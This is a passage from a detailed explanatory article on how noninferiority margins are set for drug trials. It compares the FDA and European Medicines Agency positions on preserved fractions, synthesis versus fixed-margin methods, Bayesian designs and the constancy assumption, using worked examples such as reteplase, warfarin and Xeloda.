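Regulators often express acceptable loss as a share of the control's effect. If q is the preserved fraction, the share that the new drug must be shown to keep, then

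M2 = (1 − q) × M1

In the European Medicines Agency's example, M1 is 10 points. To preserve 60% of the effect, a company would use a margin of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points.

For reteplase, the FDA set q at 0.5, which reduced streptokinase's M1 of 2.1 percentage points to an M2 of 1.05, or 105 extra deaths per 10,000 patients.

The "half" in this example is half of M1, a cautious estimate of streptokinase's effect. If streptokinase's true effect in the new trial was E, a drug that fell short of streptokinase by exactly M2 would preserve 1 − M2/E of that effect. The drug would preserve about 60% if the effect was 2.6 points, the best estimate, but only 30% if it had shrunk to 1.5 points and none if it had shrunk to 1.05 points.

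M2 therefore also gives some protection against a decline in the control's effect. With this margin, streptokinase could lose half of its assumed effect before a useless drug had more than the usual 2.5% chance of passing a conventional test. The European Medicines Agency values the preserved fraction mainly for this reason, and expects it to be "clearly larger than 0%" when the aim is to show an effect over placebo.

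The FDA separates the two purposes. A company should reduce M1 if it doubts that the control still works as well as before, then set M2 based only on how much of the remaining effect it is acceptable for patients to lose. If a company had reduced streptokinase's M1 by a fifth because of such doubts, M1 would have been 1.68 points, and half of that is 0.84. A company that only halves M1 has not fully accounted for both concerns, even if it claims to have done so.

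What counts as half of the effect also depends on how investigators measure it. For warfarin, the FDA halved the effect on the logarithmic scale and got a margin of 1.378. It could instead have halved the 47% reduction in risk, so that a new drug had to reduce risk by at least 23.65% compared with a placebo. The margin would then have been 0.7635/0.527, or about 1.45. Both margins preserve half of warfarin's effect, but a trial using 1.378 needs about a third more patients.

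The FDA used the second calculation for tenecteplase, another drug that dissolves clots. The control, alteplase, reduced the risk of death by at least 22% compared with a placebo, so tenecteplase had to reduce it by at least half that, or 11%. The margin was 0.89/0.78, or 1.14. In the trial, ASSENT II, the upper bound was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug. The trial would also have met the margin calculated on the logarithmic scale, which was 1.13.

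### Why the fraction is usually 50%

The ethical argument implies that a drug should not lose most of the control's benefit. This makes 50% an outer limit, but it does not show that a loss of 50%, or even 45%, is acceptable. The FDA calls 50% "usual practice" in trials that count deaths, heart attacks and strokes. It says this is at least partly because trials would become "impractically large" if they had to show that a drug preserved 60% or more of the benefit. It adds that companies rarely use a stricter fraction in large heart trials, even where one would be clinically reasonable.

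The reason is that the number of patients depends on the square of the margin. A drug passes if its observed shortfall plus 1.96 standard errors is less than M. If the two drugs are really equal, the observed shortfall will vary around zero, and to have a 90% chance of passing, the investigators need M to be about 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. When a proportion p of patients die on either drug, the standard error is √[2p(1 − p)/n], where n is the number of patients in each group. This gives

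n = 3.24² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of patients the trial needs. The table applies the formula to streptokinase's M1 of 2.1 percentage points, assuming 9% mortality on either drug and the conventional 95% confidence interval.

| Effect preserved | M2 (points) | Extra deaths allowed per 10,000 | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (M2 = M1) | 2.10 | 210 | 3,900 |
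| 50% | 1.05 | 105 | 15,600 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 84 | 24,400 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 53 | 62,400 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 21 | 390,000 |

A company could perhaps recruit 31,000 patients for a trial of a heart drug, but nobody is likely to recruit 780,000. The number required also depends heavily on the assumption that the drugs are equal. With a margin of 1.05 points, a trial would need only about 7,000 patients per group if the new drug truly lowered the death rate by half a point more than the existing drug. It would need about 58,000 per group if the new drug were half a point worse, which is still acceptable by this standard.

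The stricter margin requires a larger trial, but it may remove the need for a second one, which partly offsets the extra patients. A trial of 15,600 patients per group that only just excluded a loss of 1.05 points would exclude a loss of 2.1 points by more than five standard errors, which is far stronger evidence that the drug works than regulators normally require. The FDA ordinarily expects more than one trial, but it says that a single trial is usually enough for approval in such cases.

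European regulators reject feasibility as a reason for widening the margin, as their advice on drugs with no usable M1 shows. They explained in EMA's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) that the size of a study cannot change how large a difference matters to patients. This seems right as a point about justification. If patients could accept losing at most 40% of a drug's benefit, the cost of a trial would not make a loss of 50% acceptable.

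The FDA could reply that without a margin wide enough to make the trial feasible, there would be no trial, and patients might never get a drug that is as good as the old one or better. But the EMA accepted that regulators sometimes have to decide with weak evidence, and asked them to do so openly. A regulator could follow this advice and still approve the drug, but doctors would know that the trial had not ruled out an important loss.

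### Whether a fraction can justify a margin

The European Medicines Agency objects to the preserved fraction mainly because a percentage does not show what patients would lose. A company may not justify a margin on clinical grounds as a share of the control's effect unless it also considers what losing that share would mean. The agency points out that a large loss is not necessarily acceptable just because the control has a large effect.

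Suppose an antibiotic cures 80% of patients with an infection from which 20% would recover untreated. Ignoring statistical uncertainty, M1 is 60 percentage points, so a margin that preserves half of the effect is 30 points. A new antibiotic could meet this margin while leaving 30 more patients in every hundred uncured, but doctors would not consider the two drugs interchangeable. A trial with this margin would need fewer than 40 patients per group. With a margin of 10 points, which preserves 83% of the effect, it would need about 340 per group, which is still a modest number.

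The FDA does not apply the 50% rule in such cases. Its usual antibiotic margins are differences of 10 to 15 percentage points, and it says a stricter M2 may be necessary when the control's effect is large enough to make one feasible. So the 50% convention is used mainly in heart disease and similar fields, where the control's effect is small and a stricter margin would be expensive. Even there, the number of extra deaths the convention allows depends on how effective the control is.

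In 2005, the EMA said that it was not appropriate to define a margin as a proportion of the control's effect. In its 2025 draft, the agency accepts such a proportion as statistical protection when the aim is to show an effect over placebo, but still requires a separate clinical argument when the aim is to show that patients lose little by switching from the control.

This leads regulators to disagree about the synthesis method, which combines the past and new trials in one estimate. A company that uses it specifies only the fraction of the control's effect that the new drug must preserve, and never states a margin in deaths or cures. The European Medicines Agency concludes that the method is incompatible with a clinical justification. The FDA acknowledges that the method prevents doctors from choosing M2 in light of M1 before the trial, but still allows companies to use it to test whether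 a drug has preserved enough of that effect.

### Finding out what loss is acceptable

If a fraction is not enough, somebody has to say how much loss is acceptable and why. To justify that amount, the European Medicines Agency asks companies to discuss earlier trials in the same field, both those where experts considered a difference of a given size important and those where they considered it irrelevant. It also recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially when clinical evidence is sparse. If the agency's guidance on a disease already recommends a margin, companies should use it.

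The agency also warns against setting the margin with a number meant for another purpose. In some fields, researchers have estimated the "minimal clinically important difference", the smallest change that matters to patients. A loss of that size would by definition matter, so the agency expects an acceptable loss to be smaller. An acceptable loss should also be smaller than the benefit that investigators hope to find when they plan a superiority trial, and considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still accept as effective.

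Trials also often measure something other than what patients care about. A company might have to translate a small difference in a laboratory measurement into a difference in how patients feel or how long they live. If the two are weakly related, or nobody knows how closely, the translation gives little support to any particular margin.

In 2005, the EMA suggested two ways to set the margin. One applies when doctors already use several drugs interchangeably. Investigators can summarise what is known about the differences between those drugs and design the new trial to show as much about the new drug. For example, if trials of the existing drugs leave open a difference of up to 3 points, a margin of 3 would hold the new drug to the same standard. This method relies on what doctors do, which may be better evidence of the loss they accept than what they say they would do. However, doctors may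 be switching patients between drugs without realising that one is worse.

For cases with only one established drug, the agency suggested surveying the practitioners who would have to be persuaded to use the new one. They would state the range of differences they considered unimportant, and the company would base the margin on a summary of their answers. The agency added that the survey's wording should not encourage large values. It did not specify how many people to ask or which summary to use.

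The way doctors' answers are summarized can affect the margin as much as the answers themselves. Suppose ten doctors name the largest loss in cure rate that they would accept, and their answers are 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10 and 20 points. The mean is 6.8 points, but six of the ten doctors would reject a margin that wide. The median is 5. A margin that nine of the ten would accept could be no wider than 2 points, and a trial with that margin would need more than 11 times as many patients as one that used the mean. A company that chose the summary after seeing the answers could therefore strongly influence the size of its trial.

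Such a survey would also measure only doctors' opinions. Patients, who bear the loss, may weigh a lower chance of cure against side effects or inconvenience differently than doctors do. The 2025 draft mentions patient representatives but doesn't explain how to turn their views into a margin.

The EMA also offered a simple check on any proposed margin. Investigators imagine a result in which the whole confidence interval shows the new drug to be worse than the control, but by less than the margin. If they would not accept the drug after such a result, the margin is too wide. For reteplase, with a margin of 1.05 extra deaths per hundred patients, such an interval could run from 0.2 to 1.0.

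### When a loss means extra deaths

A margin is hardest to justify as clinically acceptable when the outcome is death or permanent disability. The EMA conceded that discussing how many extra deaths are acceptable is ethically very difficult, and that in some cases a margin of any size may be hard to justify. But a margin of zero would require the drug to show superiority, so a drug exactly as good as the control would pass only by chance.

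The agency answered that regulators accept some risk of inferiority whatever they do. If a trial finds no significant difference between two drugs, the new one may be worse or better, so doctors who keep using the old drug risk using the inferior one. This is a good reason not to insist on a margin of zero, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a margin of half a point and one of two points.

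For extreme cases, the EMA therefore suggested a way to avoid naming an acceptable number of deaths. The company would try to show that its drug was superior, but at a less demanding significance level than the usual 5%. Suppose the 85% confidence interval for the drug's advantage just touches zero, while the wider 95% interval extends to a disadvantage of 5 points. The drug is then borderline superior at the 15% level and borderline noninferior with a margin of 5 points. The agency admitted that the relaxed test implies a noninferiority margin.

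Unlike an ordinary noninferiority test, the relaxed test requires the drug to do better than the control in the trial. A drug truly equal to the control would pass only 7.5% of the time at the 15% level. The agency considered this tolerable because public health gains little from a second drug with the same efficacy. It was more concerned that drugs with a small real advantage usually pass and that slightly worse ones usually fail. The 2025 draft omits this option.

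### Drugs with other advantages

Patients may reasonably accept a less effective drug if it is safer or easier to take. The FDA therefore allows a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects, better tolerability or some other advantage over existing treatments. It also allows a wider M2 when the main outcome is reversible. The EMA took a similar view in 2005 and suggested that companies test for noninferior efficacy and superior safety in the same trial.

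The European Medicines Agency has since changed its position. Under the 2025 draft, a company may not use assumed advantages to justify a wider margin when it plans a trial. If the draft is adopted in this form, the two agencies could require different margins for the same drug.

The case for the new rule is that a company sets the margin before anyone knows whether the drug's expected advantage is real. Suppose a company expects a new anticoagulant to cause less bleeding, so it widens the margin from 5 points to 8. The trial then finds that patients bleed just as much as on the control, and the upper bound on the loss of efficacy is 7 points. The drug passes only because the margin was widened for a benefit it doesn't have.

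The agency recommends that the company first show that the drug has an effect over placebo, then that it is superior in the other respect. Regulators can then weigh the possible loss of efficacy against an advantage demonstrated in the trial. In the anticoagulant example, they would have little reason to accept a possible loss of 7 points with no reduction in bleeding.

This is safer for patients, but it postpones the judgement about acceptable loss until regulators have seen the results. A company would not know in advance how much efficacy regulators would give up for a given reduction in bleeding, whereas the FDA's approach settles that beforehand. A compromise would be to allow the wider margin only if the drug proved superior in the other respect, much as the EMA proposed in 2005. The new rule also matters less for advantages that are certain before the trial, such as replacing an injection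 with a tablet, because only their value to patients remains to be shown.

### When a drug narrowly misses M2

The FDA treats M1 as a firm limit but is more flexible about M2. If a company planned to exclude a loss of 50% of M1 but could exclude only a loss of 52%, the FDA might still accept the result. For reteplase, that would have meant an upper bound of 1.09 points instead of 1.05, or about 4 more possible deaths per 10,000 patients. Since 50% was never an exact measure of acceptable loss, it would be odd to reject a drug over so small a difference.

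The European Medicines Agency is more wary of results near the margin, and says that signs of poor assay sensitivity, such as the control performing differently than before, are especially relevant when the confidence interval comes close to it. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that one of drug companies' central concerns about the FDA's 2010 draft was that it defined M2 vaguely and subjectively, and that the FDA did not provide a new definition in the final version.

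The FDA's flexibility has extended well beyond 52%. It required Xeloda, an oral drug for colorectal cancer that has spread, to preserve half of the survival benefit of the standard treatment, fluorouracil with leucovorin. The estimate of that benefit came from ten trials in which patients given fluorouracil alone had a death rate about 26% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 46%) than patients given the combination. Two new trials then compared Xeloda with the combination.

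| Trial | Hazard ratio for death, Xeloda vs control (95% interval) | Largest loss of the control's benefit not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (0.84–1.18) | 90% |
| 2 | 0.92 (0.78–1.09) | 39% |

The last column comes from the synthesis method. Trial 2 met the requirement and trial 1 fell far short of it, even though patients in trial 1 survived equally well on either treatment. By the stricter fixed-margin method, trial 1 did not even exclude the M1 of 1.09. The FDA relaxed its requirement because it had two trials to consider, tumours responded significantly more often to Xeloda, and the drug is chemically very similar to fluorouracil. The estimate of the control's benefit was also conservative, since fluorouracil alone probably has some effect.

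## The case for requiring only an effect greater than placebo

The FDA would not have had to relax its standard for Xeloda if it had required only that the drug prolong survival. Both of Xeloda's trials showed that patients lived longer than they would have on fluorouracil alone, when analyzed by the synthesis method, which combines past and new trials in one estimate. The European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI), which represents more than 2,000 statisticians in ten countries, argued that a result like this should be enough. It was responding to the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010), the draft of its 2016 guidance.

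EFSPI's *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"* argue from the standard for placebo-controlled trials, in which a company has to show that its drug has an effect greater than zero, but not that it is nearly as good as the best existing treatment. Excluding a loss of M1 in a noninferiority trial also establishes an effect greater than zero, so EFSPI concluded that companies should not have to exclude a loss of M2 as well. It accepted that an indirect comparison with placebo is weaker than a direct one, and that a company might have to reduce M1 to allow for this.

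Suppose two companies develop drugs for a condition that already has an effective treatment, and each new drug has a third of that treatment's effect. One company runs a placebo-controlled trial, which is ethical because patients come to no lasting harm without treatment, and wins approval. The other runs a noninferiority trial and fails, because its drug had to preserve half of the existing treatment's effect. EFSPI thought this illogical. If a new drug must meet a higher standard because a good treatment exists, that standard should apply whichever trial the company runs.

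Like the drug companies, EFSPI considered M2 too subjective, because companies consult different advisers and so would arrive at different values. It doubted that many clinicians understand what a fraction of M1 means. It also said that letting the practicality of the trial influence M2 contradicts scientific principles.

Two EFSPI statisticians, Huitfeldt and Hummel (2011), developed the case in the journal article *The draft FDA guideline on non-inferiority clinical trials*. They objected that M2 applies a clinical standard to the end of a confidence interval, whereas regulators usually use the best estimate to judge whether an effect is large enough to matter. They also warned that a drug's approval could depend on whether it came first or second.

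Suppose drug A cures 10 percentage points more patients than a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 14, and regulators approve it. M1 is then 6 points, and a margin that preserves half of it is 3. Drug B cures 1 point more patients than A, with an interval from 5.5 points better to 3.5 points worse. The interval excludes a loss as large as M1, so B works, and it is probably slightly better than A. But B fails because the possible loss of 3.5 points exceeds the 3-point margin. If B had come first, its maker would have tested it against a placebo and probably won approval.

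There is some logic to this, because a patient who takes B now gives up A, which wasn't an option before. B fails because its trial was too small to rule out an important loss. If B really is 1 point better, a trial with about three and a half times as many patients would have a 90% chance of success. But its maker may be unable to afford one, and Huitfeldt and Hummel predicted that many effective drugs would never reach patients because the FDA worried too little about rejecting good drugs.

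### The FDA's reply

Critics told the FDA that M2 was a "comparative effectiveness" standard with no basis in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA responded in 2016 by citing an earlier policy. President Clinton and Vice President Gore had set out that policy in April 1995 in "Reinventing Regulation of Drugs and Medical Devices", part of a review of the federal government, and the FDA published it as its own position that August.

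Under this policy, a new therapy must be "as effective as alternatives that are already approved for marketing" for two kinds of disease: those that threaten life or can cause irreversible harm, such as stroke or heart attack, and contagious illnesses with serious consequences for other people, such as sexually transmitted diseases. A less effective drug for these diseases could endanger the patient or the public. The case for comparing treatments is especially strong for contagious diseases, because a patient who accepts a weaker antibiotic to avoid side effects may infect someone else.

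The policy partly answers EFSPI's complaint about trial design, because it depends on the disease, not the type of trial. A placebo is usually unethical in serious diseases, so companies tend to study them in noninferiority trials, which may be why M2 looks like a penalty for choosing that design. But the policy gives no reason to require more than M1 in a noninferiority trial for a mild, noncontagious skin infection, and there EFSPI's argument seems right.

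The policy also does not help in choosing a margin. A literal reading of "as effective as" would require a much stricter margin than the FDA's usual 50%, because a drug that may have lost almost half of the control's effect is not as effective as the control in any ordinary sense. The policy does not settle the legal question either, because it is not a statute and the FDA did not cite a provision of the Act that requires new drugs to preserve part of an older drug's effect.

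European regulators are closer to EFSPI's position. Huitfeldt and Hummel noted that the European guideline of the time let a company choose between showing an effect over placebo and showing no important loss of efficacy, whereas the FDA accepted only the second, more demanding aim. The European Medicines Agency's 2025 draft keeps this distinction. The agency commonly expects the stricter evidence for serious or irreversible harms, which resemble those in the first part of the American policy. Even for the easier aim, it usually wants a margin smaller than M1.

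### The synthesis method

EFSPI also thought the FDA was testing the wrong hypothesis. If the purpose of a trial is to find out whether a drug works, the null hypothesis should be that it does not, and regulators should control the chance of approving a drug with no effect. The fixed-margin method instead tests for a loss of M1, which EFSPI called a "nuisance parameter", a quantity needed only to estimate something else. The synthesis method avoids M1 by estimating the new drug's effect over the putative placebo directly.

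As before, D is the control's effect in the past trials, L is the new drug's shortfall in the new one and, given constancy, D − L estimates the new drug's effect over placebo. D and L come from different patients, so their errors are independent, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances:

Var(D − L) = Var(D) + Var(L) = SE<sub>H</sub>² + SE<sub>N</sub>²

The standard error is the square root of this sum, and the drug passes if

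(D − L) − 1.96 × √(SE<sub>H</sub>² + SE<sub>N</sub>²) > 0

The fixed-margin method uses SE<sub>H</sub> + SE<sub>N</sub> instead, which is larger because its square contains an extra term, 2 × SE<sub>H</sub> × SE<sub>N</sub>. Adding the standard errors would be correct only if the two errors were perfectly correlated, so that the new trial overestimated the new drug relative to the control whenever the past trials had overestimated the control's effect.

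The European Medicines Agency applies both methods to its example, in which the control had a past effect of 13 points (interval 10 to 16) with a standard error of 1.53. In the new trial, the new drug does 5 points better than the control, with a standard error of 3.06, so its estimated effect over placebo is 18 points. The standard error of this estimate is √(1.53² + 3.06²) = 3.42 by the synthesis method and 1.53 + 3.06 = 4.59 by the fixed-margin method. The table also shows the results if the new drug had done 5 points worse than the control.

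| Result of the new trial | Effect over placebo | 95% interval, synthesis | 95% interval, fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points better than control | 18 | 11.3 to 24.7 | 9.0 to 27.0 |
| 5 points worse than control | 8 | 1.3 to 14.7 | −1.0 to 17.0 |

With the better result, the drug passes easily by either method. With the worse one, it passes by synthesis because the interval lies above zero. It fails by the fixed-margin method because the loss in the new trial could be as large as 5 + 1.96 × 3.06 = 11 points, which exceeds the M1 of 10.

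The synthesis method can also test whether a drug preserves a fraction q of the control's effect. Investigators multiply both D and SE<sub>H</sub> by 1 − q and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. To test whether the drug in the European example preserves 60%, they calculate 0.4 × 13 + 5 = 10.2, with a standard error of √(0.4² × 1.53² + 3.06²) = 3.12. The drug passes because the interval, 4.1 to 16.3, is entirely above zero.

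The choice of method would have changed the verdict on ximelagatran, the anticoagulant that failed against warfarin in SPORTIF V. The FDA reports a synthesis test of whether the drug preserved half of warfarin's effect. On the logarithmic scale, half of warfarin's effect was 0.51, and ximelagatran fell short of warfarin by 0.329. The difference of 0.181 was only 0.79 standard errors, below the 1.96 needed to pass. Ximelagatran failed this test by both methods.

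The FDA did not report a synthesis-method comparison of ximelagatran with placebo, but applying the method to its figures gives an estimated risk ratio of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84). A regulator who used this method would therefore have concluded that ximelagatran prevents strokes.

### What the larger standard error protects against

If the constancy assumption holds, the fixed-margin method is stricter than regulators intend. With the standard errors in the European example, a drug passes only if D − L is more than 1.96 × 4.59 = 9.0 points. For an inert drug, D − L varies around zero with a true standard error of 3.42, so the drug passes only if D − L is more than 2.63 standard errors above zero. The chance of that is about 0.4%, compared with the 2.5% that regulators normally allow.

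If the control has become less effective since the past trials, D is too high. If the control's effect has fallen by 2.3 points, the average value of D − L for an inert drug rises from 0 to 2.3. That average is 6.7 points, or 1.96 standard errors, below the passing mark of 9.0, so the inert drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. The control's effect can therefore fall by up to 2.3 points, or about 18%, before the fixed-margin method's error rate exceeds the usual limit.

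The table shows an inert drug's chance of passing after larger falls. The last column is for a synthesis test that requires the drug to preserve half of the control's effect, assuming the past effect really was 13 points.

| Fall in the control's effect (points) | Synthesis | Fixed margin of M1 | Synthesis, half preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |
| 2.3 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
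| 5 | 31% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 6.5 | 48% | 23% | 2.5% |

Without a preserved fraction, the synthesis method does not protect against a control that has become less effective. The fixed-margin method offers some protection, but not much if the control has lost half of its effect. Requiring the drug to preserve half of the control's effect protects far more than the choice between the two standard errors does.

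These error rates also assume that investigators could repeat the past trials along with the new one. But the past trials are over, and they may have overestimated the control's effect by chance. If the control's true effect was always 10 points and the past trials happened to find 13, an inert drug has a 2.5% chance of passing with a margin of 10, but an 11% chance by the synthesis method. The European Medicines Agency also notes that the synthesis method aims to control the error across the past and new data together.

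EFSPI objected that the fixed-margin method treats the past estimate as a constant, although it is subject to chance. This criticism is fair if the aim is to control error across many drugs and sets of past trials. But a regulator deciding on one drug has only one past estimate, and publication bias makes that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. The company also knows the past results when it plans the new trial, so a biased selection of past trials can distort either method.

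A better criticism is that the fixed-margin method gives an arbitrary amount of protection. The 2.3-point allowance depends on the two standard errors, not on how much doubt there is about constancy. If the past trials had been large enough to have a standard error of 0.3, the allowance would have been only 0.6 points, although a precise estimate of a drug's past effect does not make that effect more likely to persist. The European Medicines Agency points out that a company cannot know the exact allowance when it plans the trial, because the allowance depends on the new trial's standard error, and warns that it may not be enough.

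A company could get the same protection from the synthesis method by first subtracting 2.3 points from the past effect, and in this example the two methods would then always lead to the same conclusion. EFSPI had already accepted that some discounting might be justified, so its disagreement with the FDA is about whether the discount should be automatic or its size should have to be justified. Requiring a justification is more transparent, but it calls for another judgement of the kind EFSPI disliked in M2.

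The automatic allowance also makes trials larger. In the European example, if the new drug and the control are equally effective, a company that wants a 90% chance of showing an effect over placebo needs about 50% more patients with the fixed-margin method. EFSPI said the effect on trial size would be "huge" in many cases.

### Which method each regulator accepts

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency accept the synthesis method for different purposes.

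| Question | FDA, 2016 guidance | European Medicines Agency, 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new drug have an effect over placebo? | Fixed margin | Fixed margin, or synthesis if the company justifies it |
| Has the new drug lost too much of the control's effect? | Fixed margin or synthesis | Fixed margin only |

The FDA wants companies to use the more cautious fixed-margin method for M1, where a mistake could put a useless drug on the market. The European Medicines Agency rejects the synthesis method for judging whether a loss of effect is acceptable, because the method does not express the acceptable loss in clinical units. The agency may accept synthesis for showing an effect over placebo, but the drug must preserve a fraction of the control's effect "notably larger than zero", and it encourages companies to consult regulators early. A company that plans one trial for both markets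 can avoid the conflict by using the fixed-margin method throughout.

EFSPI asked why, if the synthesis method is valid, the FDA allows it for M2 but not for M1. The error rates above suggest that the M2 test has less need of an extra allowance for a weaker control, because requiring the drug to preserve half of the control's effect already provides a large one. The M1 test only checks whether the drug has any effect, so it has no other allowance for a weaker control.

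The FDA also gives practical reasons for preferring the fixed-margin method. A fixed margin lets doctors choose M2 in advance, lets statisticians calculate how many patients the trial needs, and shows how far the company has discounted the past effect. EFSPI denied that the synthesis method was worse for planning a trial's size or applying clinical judgement. It also said that the 2010 draft guidance wrongly described the fixed-margin method as unaffected by the constancy assumption. In the final guidance, the FDA states that both methods depend on that assumption but still prefers the fixed-margin method.

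### Bayesian versions

In a Bayesian analysis, statisticians describe what they believe before the trial as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the new data. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives the probability that the drug works, which a conventional confidence interval does not. In a noninferiority trial, the prior can include past results for the control. The FDA said in 2016 that its drug and biologics centres had little experience of Bayesian noninferiority trials and advised companies to discuss them with the agency early.

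The FDA has since issued a draft on the subject, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The agency expects Bayesian methods to be especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to study. One example in the draft is a proposed noninferiority trial in children with multiple sclerosis, whose prior uses earlier studies of the active control.

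Under the draft, a trial usually succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and c is the required probability. The FDA describes several ways to choose a and c. A company can calibrate them to keep the conventional error rate at 2.5%, in which case a depends on the noninferiority margin. If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, the company can instead interpret the probability directly. A 98% probability that the drug works leaves a 2% chance that it does not, and the company and the FDA have to decide whether that is small enough for the disease in question.

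A simple Bayesian analysis gives much the same answer as the synthesis method. In the European example, the new drug is 5 points worse than the control. If the prior for the control's effect has a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 1.53, and there is no prior information about how the two drugs compare, the probability that the new drug is better than placebo is 99%. The new drug would pass if c were 97.5%.

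The Bayesian approach lets investigators include their doubt about constancy explicitly. Suppose they think the control's effect may have risen or fallen since the past trials, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The probability that the new drug works then falls to 96%, and the drug fails. This allowance is easier to explain than one that comes from adding two standard errors, but it makes the verdict depend on the choice of 3 points.

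In many trials, the new data outweigh the prior as more patients enrol, so a poorly chosen prior matters less. The FDA warns that this does not happen when the data contain little information about the quantity being estimated. A noninferiority trial without a placebo group contains no direct information about the control's effect over placebo, so enrolling more patients would not correct a mistaken prior about how much that effect has changed. Investigators have to justify that prior with outside evidence, such as the results of placebo-controlled trials of the same drug from different decades.

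The draft also lets companies set a and c according to the harm of approving an ineffective drug and the harm of rejecting an effective one, taking into account how serious the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. Such a rule would address two of EFSPI's complaints, because it gives weight to the rejection of effective drugs and can depend on the available treatments instead of the trial design. But somebody would still have to judge how many patients must be denied an effective drug to equal the harm of giving one patient an ineffective drug, and that judgement is no less subjective than the choice of M2.

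## Does the control drug still work as well as it did?

Without a placebo group, a noninferiority trial cannot test the constancy assumption. Statisticians can quantify chance error in the past and new trials with standard errors, but the FDA calls the doubt about constancy "scientific uncertainty that is largely unquantifiable".

Investigators can check whether the control group did about as well as past patients given the same treatment. A dental trial, *Treatment of Unfavorable Intrabony Defects with Autogenous Bone Graft*, compared two treatments for bone loss around teeth. Patients on the control treatment regained an average of 3.32 mm of attachment between the tooth and the surrounding tissue, close to the 3.30 mm in earlier research. The investigators concluded that the control had performed as expected, but the trial had no group given surgery without a graft. If such patients now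 regain more attachment than they used to, perhaps because surgeons have become more skilled, the control adds less than it did, and investigators could not tell this from the 3.32 mm average.

The check can also raise a false alarm. Suppose a drug used to cure 80% of patients, compared with 60% on a placebo, and now cures only 70% because the patients are sicker. If a placebo would now cure 50%, the drug's effect is still 20 percentage points.

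### What can change a drug's effect

The FDA wants the past trials and the new one to match as closely as possible in anything that might influence the control drug's effect, including the patients, their other treatments, the dose, and how investigators define and measure the outcome. This is hard when the past trials are decades old.

For example, ACE inhibitors, which relax blood vessels, repeatedly reduced deaths among heart failure patients when doctors added them to diuretics and, often, digoxin. Beta blockers and spironolactone have since become standard treatments too. The FDA says it does not know whether ACE inhibitors would still have the same effect in patients who already take these drugs.

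A change of endpoint can have a similar result. The FDA allows a company to use a different endpoint from the one in the past trials if good past data exist for the new endpoint. If the new endpoint is death or hospitalisation instead of death alone, doctors must also have sent patients to hospital for similar reasons then and now. The company may not search through many endpoints for the one on which the control drug had the largest effect.

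The control's measured advantage over placebo can change if trials handle extra medication differently, even when the endpoint is the same. Suppose past trials of a painkiller counted patients as failures if they took any other painkiller, while the new trial records everyone's pain at the end. Patients on placebo would probably take other painkillers more often and get relief from them, so the control's advantage would be smaller on the new measure. The European Medicines Agency accepts such a change if the new measure addresses a more important regulatory question. The company must then work out, under a range of plausible scenarios, how much more likely a useless drug is to pass, and account for this when setting the margin.

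The FDA compared the six past trials of warfarin with SPORTIF V, the trial of ximelagatran. The table shows some of the features it examined. The INR measures how slowly blood clots, so a higher target means stronger treatment.

| Feature | Six past trials | SPORTIF V |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 65 to 73 | 72 |
| Previous stroke or brief stroke-like attack | 0% to 8% in five trials, 100% in EAFT | 18% |
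| Weak main pumping chamber of the heart | 8% to 50% | 39% |
| Target INR | From 1.4–2.8 to 2.8–4.2 | 2–3 |
| Main outcome | From one type of stroke alone to a mix of strokes, clots, heart attacks and vascular deaths | Any stroke, or a clot elsewhere |

Warfarin's similar effect across such different trials supports constancy, and SPORTIF V falls within their range on every numerical feature in the table. But all six past trials were published within about four years, so they cannot show the effect of anything that changed later. For example, doctors may have become better at keeping patients at the target INR, which would make warfarin more effective and the margin stricter than necessary. New treatments may also have prevented some of the strokes that warfarin used to prevent. The FDA could not compare patients' other medication because the publications did not report it consistently.

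### Evidence that effects shrink

In the six trials of aspirin after a heart attack, the drug's effect on deaths seemed to fade over the years. The FDA notes this decline. However, the decline depends heavily on the last trial, AMIS, which was unsuccessful, since the confidence intervals of the other five overlap widely.

Evidence from many drugs is more informative. In *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, Duro, Julious and Ren (2022) examined 236 reviews published in 2015 and 2016 by Cochrane, a network of researchers who summarise medical evidence. Each review pooled at least four trials against placebo, no treatment or usual care. Together the reviews covered 2,489 trials, dating back to 1931. To compare different outcomes, Duro and colleagues expressed every effect in standard deviations.

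In 58.5% of reviews, the correlation between a trial's year of publication and the size of its effect was negative, meaning that later trials tended to find smaller effects. The average correlation was −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to −0.03). Placebo groups tended to do better in later trials, with an average correlation of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13), while patients on the active treatment showed no clear trend.

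On average, then, effects shrank, but the trend was weak. The correlation was strongly negative (below −0.5) in 20% of reviews and strongly positive in only 9%. Many of the strong negative correlations could be due to chance, because half of the reviews had seven trials or fewer, and with seven trials, chance alone would produce a correlation below −0.5 about 13% of the time. But chance would produce equally strong positive correlations just as often, so the imbalance between the two is better evidence of a real decline than the 20% figure alone.

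Duro and colleagues also tested how well the earlier trials in each review predicted the latest one. An increase of one unit in the earlier estimate went with an increase of 0.88 in the latest trial's effect, which they interpreted as a 12% reduction. The confidence interval for the 0.88 runs from 0.76 to 1.01, so it includes 1, which would mean no reduction. Their equation also has separate terms for the year of the latest trial and the number of years that the earlier trials spanned, and both lower the predicted effect further, so 12% is not an average rate of decline.

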